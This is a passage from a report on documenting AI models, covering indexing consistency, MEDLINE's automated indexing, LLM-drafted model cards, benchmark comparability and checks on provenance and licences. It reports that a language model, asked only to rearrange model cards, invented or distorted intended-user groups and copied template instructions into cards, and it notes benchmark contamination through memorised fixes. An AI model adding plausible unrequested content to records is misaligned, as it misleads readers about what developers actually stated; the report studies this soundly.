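Agreement among the students was slightly higher with scope notes than with the standard thesaurus, but agreement among the professionals was lower. In both groups, agreement was highest with the simplest tool. An earlier test of 25 novices by Hudon, a Canadian researcher, also found that definitions did not improve agreement on the full set of terms, though they may have helped people agree on the most important one.

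This is weak evidence against scope notes. Only three professionals used each version, so one unusual person could have changed the result, and none of the participants had used the vocabulary before. The notes also came from specialised dictionaries. They define each term, but a developer cannot tell from a definition of "hallucination" whether the term covers a model's false claim to have run a test. A note that settles known borderline cases could work much better, but nobody in these studies tested one. The results do show that adding notes to a vocabulary does not guarantee agreement, so its maintainers should measure agreement before and after adding them.

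Improving the field itself may be more effective. Arda and colleagues recommend clearer definitions for ambiguous fields. An application profile could define the publisher as the organisation that makes the files available for download, and place the conference or journal in the citation. This choice is somewhat arbitrary, but people can follow it. Shortening a vocabulary also helps, but broader terms are less informative. Two people will nearly always agree that a model generates text, because the term covers so much.

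Training volunteers can reveal problems with the instructions as well as with the volunteers' work. Before the main CroissantMiner study, 18 volunteers rated the same 15 entries as true or false. Many answers were partly right, so the team switched to three ratings. The lead author also checked the volunteers' ratings against the papers, assigned the hardest fields to the most reliable volunteers, and continued to spot-check their work afterwards. The agreement scores therefore come from a group that was supervised much more closely than the typical author of a model card.

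A majority of raters agreed on 95% of the entries, and two of the researchers decided the rest. This is a sensible way to produce one answer for each entry, but it doesn't make an unclear field any clearer. If two of three raters think the publisher is the host, the host goes into the record, but three other raters might have chosen the university.

### When a program does the indexing

Using a program is an attractive remedy for disagreement because it can apply the same rules to every article. The National Library of Medicine has taken this approach further than any AI platform. Its first program began suggesting headings in 2002. Human indexers, paid by the article by the library's contractors, consulted it for 16% of their articles that year and for 62% in 2014, according to Mork and colleagues. Staff reported that the suggestions helped new indexers learn the vocabulary faster, though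 some experienced indexers still worked faster without them.

In 2014 the program's main headings matched the final human choices 35% of the time by Hooper's measure. In a group of journals that suited the program, the figure was 49%, about the same as for Funk and Reid's pairs of human indexers. But for those journals a person made the final choices by correcting the program's list, so some of the agreement came from starting with that list.

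In April 2022, for reasons of time, cost and volume, the library moved to automated indexing for all MEDLINE articles, with people reviewing only some of the results. *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts* (Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that human indexing took two to three months and cost about $10 an article. MEDLINE added almost 1.3 million articles in 2023.

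Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, who are medical librarians, examined 711 records that the program had indexed in early 2023 without human correction. They judged that 47% had at least one deficiency. The most common deficiency, found in 43% of records, was an important concept that the program had missed entirely. An article about a video for teaching patients, for example, had no heading for education.

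Some of the wrong headings are easy to explain. The same article abbreviated "chronic urticaria", a skin condition, as CU, and the program indexed it under copper, whose chemical symbol is Cu. It put an article on cauliflower-shaped warts under the cabbage family. A study of malnutrition in older Ethiopians received the heading for newborn infants, probably because most of the similar articles in the database were about infants. The program based some of its headings on similar records, so one mistake could help cause others.

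The 47% figure is limited evidence of how well machines index. The librarians did not test human indexing in the same way, and Funk and Reid's results suggest that it would have had many gaps too. The librarians were also not trained indexers, and they did not check whether they agreed on the main concepts of each article. The figure does not describe the current system, because in April 2024 the library replaced this rule-based program with one that learns from past indexing.

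Still, the mistakes show a danger of uniformity. When people index a subject inconsistently, a search under one heading finds only some of the articles, and the incomplete results may prompt the searcher to try another heading. If a program always misses the subject, the search finds nothing, and it looks as though nobody has written about it. A uniform mistake is easier to repair once someone notices it, because one change to the program can correct every record, but comparing the program's output with itself will never reveal the mistake.

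### Language models that draft cards

Language models can now write whole records, and developers have good reason to use them. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required Croissant files with fields on responsible use for datasets submitted in 2026. Arda and colleagues tested how well models can fill in such a file from a paper. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.709 out of 1, excluding the model that had written the original drafts. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can determine which of three meanings of "publisher" the reader has in mind.

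Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, tried an easier task first. They gave a Gemini model 48 existing Hugging Face cards and told it to rearrange each under standard headings, based on those of Mitchell and colleagues, without adding anything. It did this well in most respects. Only 1.9% of the sections contained misplaced material, and in the typical card 4.5% of the original facts were missing. When the researchers ran the program three times, the versions of a typical card had a similarity of 0.97 out of 1.

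Another program computes that similarity score by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its general meaning and comparing the lists. The score shows that the output was stable but doesn't measure whether it was right. In 15 of the 48 cards, the model invented or distorted something in the section on intended users. It tended to add groups such as researchers, businesses and educators, even when the original card mentioned few or none of them. Yet this section's average similarity across the three runs was 0.92. The section on ethical considerations also had problems in 15 cards, and in ten of these the model copied the template's instructions into the card.

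Such additions are hard to spot because they are plausible and sound alike. A reader who found "researchers, developers, businesses and educators" on hundreds of model cards might conclude that the cards' developers agreed on who should use their models, when many of them might never have considered the question.

Toma and colleagues then removed the cards and had a newer Gemini model write replacements from the models' files and papers. A jury of language models judged 26 of the 48 new cards entirely correct and found one to three faulty sections in each of the others. The most common fault was a figure that did not match the source the card cited. These results should be treated with some caution, because one of the two main jurors was the model that had written the cards, and the researchers did not check its verdicts by hand.

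Using several different models does not necessarily restore the independence of separate indexers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, had three small language models draft cards from the same evidence and measured how similar the drafts were. Ethical considerations was one of the sections where the drafts matched most closely, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of evidence. With little evidence to draw on, the drafts had little room to differ, so three matching drafts do not amount to three independent confirmations. This resembles the raters' agreement on the empty fields in the CroissantMiner study.

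Human judges are inconsistent too. Zhang and colleagues asked two experts to score 100 finished cards from 1 to 5. For one set of cards, the first expert's scores averaged 4.48 and the second's averaged 3.67. The experts also disagreed about which of two editing programs had produced the better cards, though both preferred the edited cards to the unedited drafts. They agreed perfectly on whether a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page all described the same model or dataset. People seem to be much more reliable at identifying a thing than at judging how well someone has described it.

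A platform that uses a language model to draft its cards could still measure agreement properly by asking two people to fill in a small sample of records, without seeing the draft or each other's answers, and comparing all three versions field by field. If the people agree with each other but not with the model, the drafting instructions need revising. If the people also disagree with each other, the field probably needs a clearer definition. For the field on intended users, the platform should ask the developer before showing any draft, because the files may not contain the answer.

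## Recording evaluation results so that scores can be compared

The evaluation section of a model card is usually a table of benchmark names and scores. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, for example, tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Its name works like a catalogue heading, but there is usually no authority record to show which test a developer ran. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that documentation for important models should give exact benchmark names. That would clear up abbreviations and misspellings, but two teams can still use the same name for different procedures.

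Scores on the same benchmark can come from tests run in different ways. The benchmark's maintainers may have corrected some questions since the first version, and a tester may use only a subset. The prompt, which is the text the model receives, varies in wording and in the number of worked examples. Some testers let the model search the web or run code. Some allow one attempt at each task, while others allow several and count the best. A scoring rule may accept any correct answer or only one in the expected format. The software that runs the test has its own settings. The date of the test also matters because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

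### How one model got different MMLU scores in 2023

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA led the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, but its score there on the MMLU benchmark was much lower than the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences in the testing software. Meta had adapted the program that MMLU's creators at Berkeley wrote, while the leaderboard used the LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Stanford had a third program that ran MMLU, called HELM.

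All three programs used the same set of questions and normally gave the model five worked examples first. Their prompts differed slightly. The Harness left out an opening line that named the subject, and it put the word "Choices" before the four options. The scoring rules differed more. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and each program used those probabilities in its own way:

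- The original program compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as the model's answer.
- HELM made the model write an answer. If the most probable next word was "Zygote", the model got no point, even if it ranked the correct letter above the other three.
- The Harness compared the probabilities of the four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

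Hugging Face ran all three programs on eight models. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | HELM | Harness | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7% | 48.8% | 63.6% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3% | 45.7% | 58.4% |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6% | 33.3% | 26.2% |

Falcon came first under the Harness and third under the other two programs. LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower under the Harness than under HELM, but GPT-NeoX scored nearly 8 points higher, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into the other. GPT-NeoX's HELM score was close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Because the prompts and scoring rules changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to these differences.

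The Harness's maintainers then rewrote their MMLU test to match the original, so even "MMLU, run with the Harness" can now refer to two different tests. Hugging Face avoided this ambiguity by citing the exact revision of each program. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a separate leaderboard with standard prompts and published every prompt and answer.

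Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) describes MMLU as saturated, with scores above 91%. Developers have moved on to harder benchmarks, many of which test agents (models that use tools over many steps). The procedures for these tests can differ in more ways than those for MMLU.

### Two scores for Claude Opus 5

In early September 2026, four companies released models within a week, each with a table comparing its model with rival models. Marie (2026) put the tables side by side in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's own table and 50.3% in Meta's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 19.6% in Anthropic's table and 46.7% in Meta's.

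Marie thinks differences this large suggest a change in the benchmark version, the tools, the limits on the model's effort, the scoring or the surrounding software. Her inference is reasonable because both models' scores rose by a similar amount and stayed in the same order. Mixing the tables can produce the wrong ranking. Anthropic's newer model, Fable 5.1, scored 31.4% in its own table, according to the software company Vellum, beating Opus 5 by 4.5 points. Someone who took the Opus 5 score from Meta's table would conclude that Fable 5.1 was far worse.

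Matching scores can also mislead. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Opus 5 scores 75.4% in both Anthropic's and Google's tables and 68.3% in Meta's. Marie found that Google had copied its figure from Anthropic, so the two matching figures count as one measurement.

Sometimes scores differ because the model was run with different settings. *Life After Llama* reports two results for Meta's Muse Spark on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions across many disciplines. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 39.9% in the model's "thinking" mode, and Meta reported 58% in its "contemplating" mode. Both figures may be correct, but a card that gives either one without naming the mode is incomplete.

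An agent's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and determines when it stops. Many developers call this a harness, which can be confused with EleutherAI's testing program. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three scaffolds on 50 tasks. The same model's pass rate differed by up to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and the number of tokens (pieces of text) it used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. With only 50 tasks, chance could explain all but the largest difference in pass rates, but it is a less likely explanation for the difference in token use.

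*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the research group CAIS, also found that GPT-5.4 models did better in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in one that offered only a command line. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing resources available during a test can change scores by more than the few points that often separate the leading models. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues that the scaffold, the environment and the context can each matter about as much as a new generation of model.

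An agent's score describes a model and a scaffold together. Under Dublin Core's one-to-one principle, the pair should have its own record, linked to the model's. The NIST draft has no template for such a record. Amironesei and Dunietz leave the documentation of whole AI systems to future work because they consider practices at that level less mature.

### Shared formats for results

Two formats for recording scores appeared in February 2026. One is Hugging Face's Community Evals. Its documentation, *Evaluation Results*, explains that each score is stored in a small file in the model's repository, and that the platform copies the score to the model's page and to a leaderboard for the benchmark. The file must give the benchmark, the task and the score, but everything else is optional.

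The other format, *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026), comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions. Its records are longer, with separate parts for who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. A second file can hold every question and answer. Contributors may leave most fields blank, because a stricter format would exclude most existing results.

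| What can differ | Community Evals | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset version | Optional field | Optional detail |
| Subset | Required task name | Name of the evaluation; the second file can list the exact questions |
| Prompt wording | Free-text note | Optional field; full prompts in the second file |
| Worked examples | Free-text note, such as "8-shot" | Optional detail; visible in the full prompts |
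| Tools | Free-text note, such as "no-tools" | Tool settings, for tests of agents |
| Number of attempts | Free-text note | Optional setting |
| Scoring rule | In the benchmark's own file, not with the score | Type of score, its range and whether higher is better |
| Software | Free-text note or link | Testing software, and the service or program that ran the model |
| Date | Optional; otherwise the date of upload | Time of the evaluation |

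In Community Evals, the benchmark's own file describes a standard procedure for running the test, but a contributor can also submit a score from a paper that used a different one. Only the "verified" badge shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's service with a known program. If someone uploads a two-year-old score without a date, the default date makes it look new.

The information people enter matters more than the fields a format provides. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* reports a total of about 229,000 results for more than 22,000 models. As with Croissant, software produces many of these records automatically, and it can't supply settings that nobody published. In an analysis by Batzner and colleagues, 98% of results did not identify the service that ran the model. On average across the 31 kinds of source, only 23% of results included the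 temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

The scoring rule is the best argument for a detailed format. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is *e* raised to the power *L*/*N*, where *L* is the model's total error on the text and *N* is the text's length. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words on the same text with the same total error. For an older model, OPT 6.7B, the figures are 10.86 and 12.29. Llama's perplexity is therefore about half of OPT's by tokens but nearly three quarters of it by words. The ratio changes because Llama splits the text into more tokens than OPT does, so counting by tokens divides its total error by a larger number.

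The EvalEval Coalition has a crosswalk between the two formats, a program that turns an Every Eval Ever record into a Community Evals file for any of four benchmarks. It converts the benchmark, task, score and date, and links to the full record, which contains the settings. Jackson and colleagues recommended this approach for library records. But when the program checks for existing scores, it compares only the benchmark and the task, so a result with tools and a result without them would appear as a conflict. Model owners can also hide results on their own pages, so a missing score there is not evidence that the model is untested.

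A third project, *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to an authority file. It combines the Every Eval Ever results with information about models and benchmarks, and matches different names for the same thing to one identifier. It also breaks a benchmark's name into levels. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes a score for accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family, as Artificial Analysis ran it.

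Merging names can also treat different versions as one model. One of their examples treats "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" as the same model, but OpenAI also used "gpt-4" for an earlier version, just as Ollama moved the name "mistral" from one version to another.

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested a model on the same benchmark, the developers' results included none of these settings, while the outsiders' results included 16.6% of them on average.

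Only 1.8% of pairs of model and benchmark had scores from more than one party, so readers can seldom check one score against another. Among 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same metric, 94 (52%) differed by more than 5%. Among all pairs with scores from more than one party, only 7.2% differed by that much. The rate of disagreement depends on which results one treats as comparable.

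Benchmarks need descriptions too. BenchmarkCards, another format, covers a benchmark's purpose, data, scoring and limitations. Language models now draft these cards from papers and repositories. Reuel and colleagues were able to match a card to 211 of their 635 benchmarks.

### An authority record for SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems in which a model receives a software project and a description of a fault, and tries to fix the fault. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, has a page titled *SWE-bench Verified* with numbered versions and dated change notes, much like a library's authority record. A minimal record based on that page needs one part for the benchmark and another for the procedure used to run it, because one benchmark can have many procedures, as one work can have many translations.

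| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | |
| Preferred name | SWE-bench Verified |
| Publisher and date | OpenAI, August 2024 |
| Part of | SWE-bench |
| Do not confuse with | SWE-bench Pro |
| Contents | 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects |
| **Procedure** | |
| Identifier | Epoch AI, version 2.0.3, 6 March 2026 |
| Subset | 484 problems, one with an amended list of tests |
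| Prompt | Epoch AI's published prompt, which forbids changing the tests |
| Scaffold and tools | Simple loop; command line and two tools for editing files |
| Limits | 2 million new tokens and 20 million reused ones |
| Environment | Isolated container with no internet access |
| Scoring rule | Share of problems for which the project's own tests pass |
| Change note | Version 2.0.0 (12 February 2026) raised scores significantly; do not compare with earlier versions |
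| **To state with each score** | Exact model, its settings, attempts per problem, date of the run |

With this record, a reader can compare two models that Epoch AI ran under version 2.0.3 with the same scaffold and number of attempts, though chance still affects their scores. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 80% on 484 problems, the standard error is 1.8 points, which gives a margin of about 3.6 points either way. Scores of 80% and 82% are therefore too close to rank, although comparing the two models problem by problem could give a clearer answer.

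Comparing versions 2.0.1 and 2.0.3 is probably safe too, because Epoch AI did not expect the changes between them to affect scores. Comparing version 2.0.3 with anything from before February 2026 would be misleading, because gains from better scaffolding and higher limits would look like progress in the models.

Differences in the subset matter less than they appear to. Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its computers, and calculates that doing the same would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Even if a model solved every other problem and none of the 16, leaving them out would add only 3.2 points to its score. OpenAI chose its own subset of 477 problems for GPT-5, and Anthropic chose one of 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. With these numbers on record, a reader can at least work out how much the exclusions could change a score.

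The record is not enough to compare Epoch AI's score for one model with a developer's own score for another, because the developer may have used a different scaffold, prompt and limits. The developer would need to publish its own procedure record, and even then readers would know how the procedures differed but not how much the differences affected the scores. The only sure way to compare the models is to run both under the same procedure.

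Following the same evaluation procedure may not be enough to make scores comparable either. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of Stanford's HELM tests on three models and compared the answers with the official ones. In one test, the rows in the data had changed order, which caused the software to select different questions. In another, the official record contained blank answers from a model called Pythia, which had scored zero, but the new run produced actual answers. The researchers found both problems because they had the individual questions and answers. With only the scores and settings, they would have known that something differed but not what.

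### A recorded procedure and a valid test

A complete record makes a score repeatable, but the benchmark may still not measure what its name suggests. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified as a better test of programming ability than the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped using the benchmark, partly because models had seen benchmark material during training (contamination).

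The problems come from public projects, so their solutions are public too. Epoch AI deletes each project's later history from the container so that a model can't look up the human fix, but it can't remove fixes the model memorized during training. A model that reproduces a memorized fix gets the same mark as one that works it out. Even if two models were tested under identical procedures and their scores were comparable, the higher score might reflect more memorization.

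Faulty tests cause the opposite error, because a model may fix a fault correctly but fail for giving a function a different name from the one the tests expect. Epoch AI, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", has estimated that 5–10% of the problems contain errors. At scores above 90%, a model's remaining failures may reflect those errors more than its programming ability.

Whether a score is valid also depends on what someone wants to measure. Vellum reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 received zero on AutomationBench wherever its safeguards intervened. This rule makes sense for a business that wants to know how often the product will finish the job, but it works poorly for a researcher studying what the underlying model can do, because it treats blocked tasks as tasks the model is unable to do.

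Evidence of validity must come from studying the benchmark itself. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail containing the results of any audits, checks for leaked answers, and the unstated requirements that the tests assume. The leaderboard should also give a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems. A model whose score falls sharply on that subset may owe some of its original score to leaked answers or faulty tests. The benchmark's authority record should link to these findings and give their dates, because the same score may be good evidence of programming ability for a model from 2024 but not for one from 2026.

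## Checking whether a consistent record is true

Records can be consistent and still be false. Suppose a developer copies another company's model, changes a few details and announces that it trained the model from scratch. Every platform could repeat this claim under the developer's authorised name, with the approved term for a model with no parent.

A cataloguer can look up how to write the parent's name in the authority file only after learning that there is a parent, so better names and terms would not help.

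*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes how outsiders showed in June 2024 that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that some developers falsely claim original training for models that clearly derive from public ones. Whether a record is true depends on where its author got the facts, and readers can find out whether it is true only if someone else can check those facts.

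### How cataloguers get their facts

Cataloguers usually describe a book with a copy in front of them. A Library of Congress (2007) manual describes recataloguing as work done "usually with item in hand". Cataloguing rules prescribe which parts of the book to copy from. The title comes from the title page, and a date the cataloguer worked out from other evidence goes in square brackets. Another cataloguer with a copy can check the record against the same pages. The cataloguer doesn't work for the publisher, and gains nothing by making the book sound better than it is.

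Some catalogue records have to be made before the book is printed. Under the Library of Congress' Cataloging in Publication programme, a publisher sends in the full text, or at least certain core parts, and a cataloguer makes a record from that. The publisher prints the record on the copyright page, and the library distributes a machine-readable version to large libraries and book vendors. According to the library's *Process* page, staff correct the record after the publisher sends a copy of the finished book. They add details such as its size and number of pages, check whether the title, author or subject has changed, and distribute the record again.

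The sample record in the Library of Congress' *CIP Data* is for *World Without Birds*, by Nick Lund. It has no page count, and the year is in square brackets. Its summary praises the book's "gorgeous, colorful pictures", but the quotation marks around the summary and the words "Provided by publisher" at the end show that the library is repeating the publisher's praise without vouching for it. A model card has no such marks, because the developer wrote all of it.

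Librarians do not recheck every early record. In a related programme, the library kept only about 60% of the titles it received, according to the Library of Congress newsletter *LCCN, December 18, 2013* (2013). Librarians completed the records for those titles by examining the books, and presumably left the other early records as they were.

A cataloguer also checks only that the record matches the book, not whether Lund is right about birds. Most of the facts in the record appear on the book or can be measured with a ruler. The most important statements on a model card, however, concern events inside a company, such as what data it collected and what it threw away.

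### What a stranger can check in a released model

A model's publisher usually writes its model card, and readers mostly can't inspect the training data. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 1.9 million Hugging Face models in August 2025. Only 7.1% of the records listed a training dataset in the field for it, and 29.6% listed a base model. Some developers may have described their data in prose instead. But even when a developer names a public dataset, readers have only the developer's word that the model was trained on that dataset alone.

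The NIST draft by Amironesei and Dunietz recommends that documentation be factual and based on evidence, but does not require it. Its requirements concern fields, so a developer could enter a false account of the training data in the correct field and still conform.

How much a stranger can check varies from field to field:

| Field | What a stranger can do | What still rests on the developer's word |
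|---|---|---|
| File format, number of parameters | Read them from the files | Nothing |
| Licence | Read the licence text, if the developer included it | Whether the developer had the right to grant it |
| Parent model | Compare the weights with those of possible parents | Any parent whose weights are not public |
| Test scores | Run the tests again | Whether the model saw the answers in training |
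| Training data | Inspect the dataset, if it is public | Whether the developer used it, and what else they used |
| Energy used in training | Make a rough estimate from the model's size | The actual figure |
| Consent of the people in the data | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce a long passage from memory, which is strong evidence that the passage was in its training data. A failed attempt is very weak evidence that the passage was absent, because models don't memorize most of their training data.

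Parentage is the field where checking has advanced furthest. Fine-tuning barely changes the overall direction of a model's weights, so the numbers in a fine-tuned model still resemble the numbers at the same positions in its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's program, modelDNA, reads a sample of these positions instead of downloading the whole model. One of its measures is the cosine similarity between the two samples, *x* and *y*:

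Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / (√Σ*xᵢ*² × √Σ*yᵢ*²)

The result is 1 if the two sets of numbers are in exact proportion and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A quantised copy of Mistral 7B v0.1 scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The program needed only 149 MB of the copy's 4.4 GB file.

The program can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are samples from the parents, the sample from the merged model is roughly α₁*x*₁ + α₂*x*₂, where the shares α₁ and α₂ add up to 1. Parents that come from the same base are almost identical, so the program first subtracts one model's numbers from the others and fits the shares to the differences. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimated shares were within 0.011 of the true ones.

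Bin Adil and Aamir tested the program on 15 models and eight possible parents, or 120 pairs. It found all 13 true parents and made no false accusations among the other 107 pairs. That is a good result, but the true false-accusation rate could still be nearly 3%, which would mean many false accusations on a platform with millions of models. The correct answers also came from the developers' own reports and release notes, so the test depends on the developers' honesty.

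A match does not show which developer copied, because the cosine is the same whichever model comes first. Establishing that requires release dates or other records. The program may also be unable to tell whether a model came from version 0.1 or version 0.3 of Mistral 7B, because the two are so alike. It can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers without using its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which presents another method of comparing weights, warns that a match does not by itself prove where a model came from or that anyone did wrong. It recommends combining the scores with release records and human review.

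### Correct terms and wrong licences

The licence field suits a closed list better than almost any other field, and people tend to agree on what to put in it. This makes it a good test of how far agreed terms lead to true records.

In the best-known early audit, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections that developers used for fine-tuning (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, *The Data Provenance Initiative*, 2023). The team gathered everything that GitHub, Hugging Face, the index Papers with Code and the collections themselves reported about each dataset. Annotators then looked for a licence that the creators had given specifically to the data, since a licence in a GitHub repository may cover only the code. Finally, the team sorted the licences by whether they permitted commercial, non-commercial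 or only academic use.

Each of the three platforms listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After the search, no licence could be found for only 31%, so in many cases the creators had granted a licence that the platform's record omitted.

Mahari and colleagues also report that Hugging Face's category differed from theirs for 66% of the datasets, but this figure includes datasets for which Hugging Face gave no licence. Their table shows that Hugging Face gave a licence for 569 datasets, and that the team could find no licence from the creators for 175 of these. Of the remaining 394, Hugging Face had the right category for 260, a category that was too permissive for 124 and one that was too strict for ten. So where both sources had a licence, about a third of the platform's entries were wrong, and the wrong entries were nearly always too permissive, which would get a user into trouble.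 The team thought that contributors had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's licence.

Some of the 124 may be disagreements about law. The team treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence, although it is disputed whether those terms bind people who got the output from someone else. The audit is also three years old and covers one kind of dataset. The team compared platforms' records with what creators said, so the audit could not show whether the creators owned the data they were licensing.

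Licences also change as people build on one another's work. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed licences from datasets to models to applications on GitHub. When a dataset had a non-commercial licence, the model trained on it had one only 20.7% of the time. For share-alike licences, which require people to release adaptations under the same or compatible terms, the figure was 3.9%. Most of the models instead had a permissive licence (one with few conditions, such as MIT or Apache-2.0).

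Jewitt and colleagues count 35.5% of the links between models and applications as violations of the model's licence. This figure depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences are compatible, and it drops to 3.2% with the European Commission's compatibility table. The difference comes mainly from special AI licences, which restrict what people may do with a model. Permissively licensed applications that use models under these licences make up 85% of the violations, and without them the rate would be about 5%. Jewitt and colleagues correctly argue that the European table misses obligations specific to AI. But developers can often license their own code permissively while the model keeps its own terms, and a program that only downloads a model when it runs may not be redistributing it. The 35.5% is therefore better read as the share of links worth checking for violations.

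The licences of fine-tuned models provide a clearer example. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced licences through family trees of models on Hugging Face. The licence for Google's Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it forbids some uses, including sexual chatbots. When the licence changed between a Gemma model and its descendant, it most often became Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. A developer who enters "Apache-2.0" for a Gemma derivative is using a valid controlled term but promising rights that they probably can't give.

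Some datasets and models have a licence label but no licence text. In a 2026 audit of datasets and models with permissive labels, Jewitt and Rajbahadur found the full text with only 3.5% of the datasets and 4.2% of the models, compared with 91.9% of GitHub applications. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 well-known organisations, only seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. The label may still be true, since a developer who marks a model "MIT" presumably means it, but the conditions are in the missing text. The licence also requires people who share the model to pass on the copyright notice, and they can't do so if it is missing. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that the platforms' design explains much of the gap, since GitHub users expect to see a licence file, while Hugging Face users are asked to enter a licence in the card's metadata.

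### What counts of complete records miss

Most large audits of model cards measure how many sections are filled in, because a program can do that for thousands of cards. They don't check whether the contents are true. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Their program identified sections by keywords, such as "CO2" for environmental impact. It found a training section in 74.3% of the cards, a limitations section in 17.4%, an evaluation section in 15.4% and an environmental impact section in 2.0%.

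These numbers are useful evidence of what developers left out, but not that the rest was true. The same applies to Mamirov and colleagues' figures on the subjects that cards cover. A limitations section that omits the model's worst fault counts the same as an honest one. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 seem to have come from two automatic training tools that generate part of the card. This may be an advantage for these sections, because software that runs the training can record an emissions estimate during the run, while a person who writes the card later may have to guess.

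Liang and colleagues also tested whether more detailed cards attract users. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes for each. Over the next three weeks, downloads of these models rose moderately compared with similar models. The employee presumably hadn't trained the models, so the cards could include only what an outsider could find out. People may therefore trust a model more because its card is longer, which gives a dishonest developer a reason to write a long one.

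A 2026 survey by Ajibode and colleagues suggests that users worry more about false documentation than missing documentation. When asked for their three main concerns about reusing a model, 42.1% included performance that doesn't match the claims, and 31.6% included incomplete or unclear documentation. One user wrote that "many models did not match the performance that the official docs claimed". Some of these mismatches may come from different test procedures rather than false scores.

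Only 22.0% of publishers said they fully documented more than four fifths of their models. Among those who answered a question about the causes, 64.1% said time pressure often or always got in the way, while 12.8% said the same of competitive concerns. Time pressure seems to be a bigger problem than secrecy, though respondents who were keeping secrets might not admit it in a survey.

To verify a base model, 60.0% of surveyed publishers and 40.0% of surveyed users relied on the platform's tags and model cards, which developers write. Only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of users inspected the weights or did another kind of manual audit. Most of this verification compares one statement by a developer with another by the same developer.

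The survey also contains a small naming problem. Ajibode and colleagues report that publishers mostly put test results in the README file, while users most often expect them in the model card. On Hugging Face, these are the same file, so some of the reported mismatch may be two names for one thing, which an authority file could fix.

Studies of automatically written cards have a similar limit. Toma and colleagues judged their generated cards against the developers' own papers and files, so a card that contained a false statement from a paper could still count as correct.

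### What each kind of check establishes

Hashes and signatures reliably identify a file and whoever vouched for it, but they establish the least about a record's content. If a developer signs the model card as well as the weights, readers know who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since. The developer then can't quietly rewrite an embarrassing claim, but the signature is valid even if the card was false when it was signed.

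Cryptographic proofs may eventually replace the developer's word about which files went into training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviews methods that let a developer prove they trained a model by a specific process while keeping the details private. Such a proof could not show whether the people who appear in the files had agreed to their use in training.

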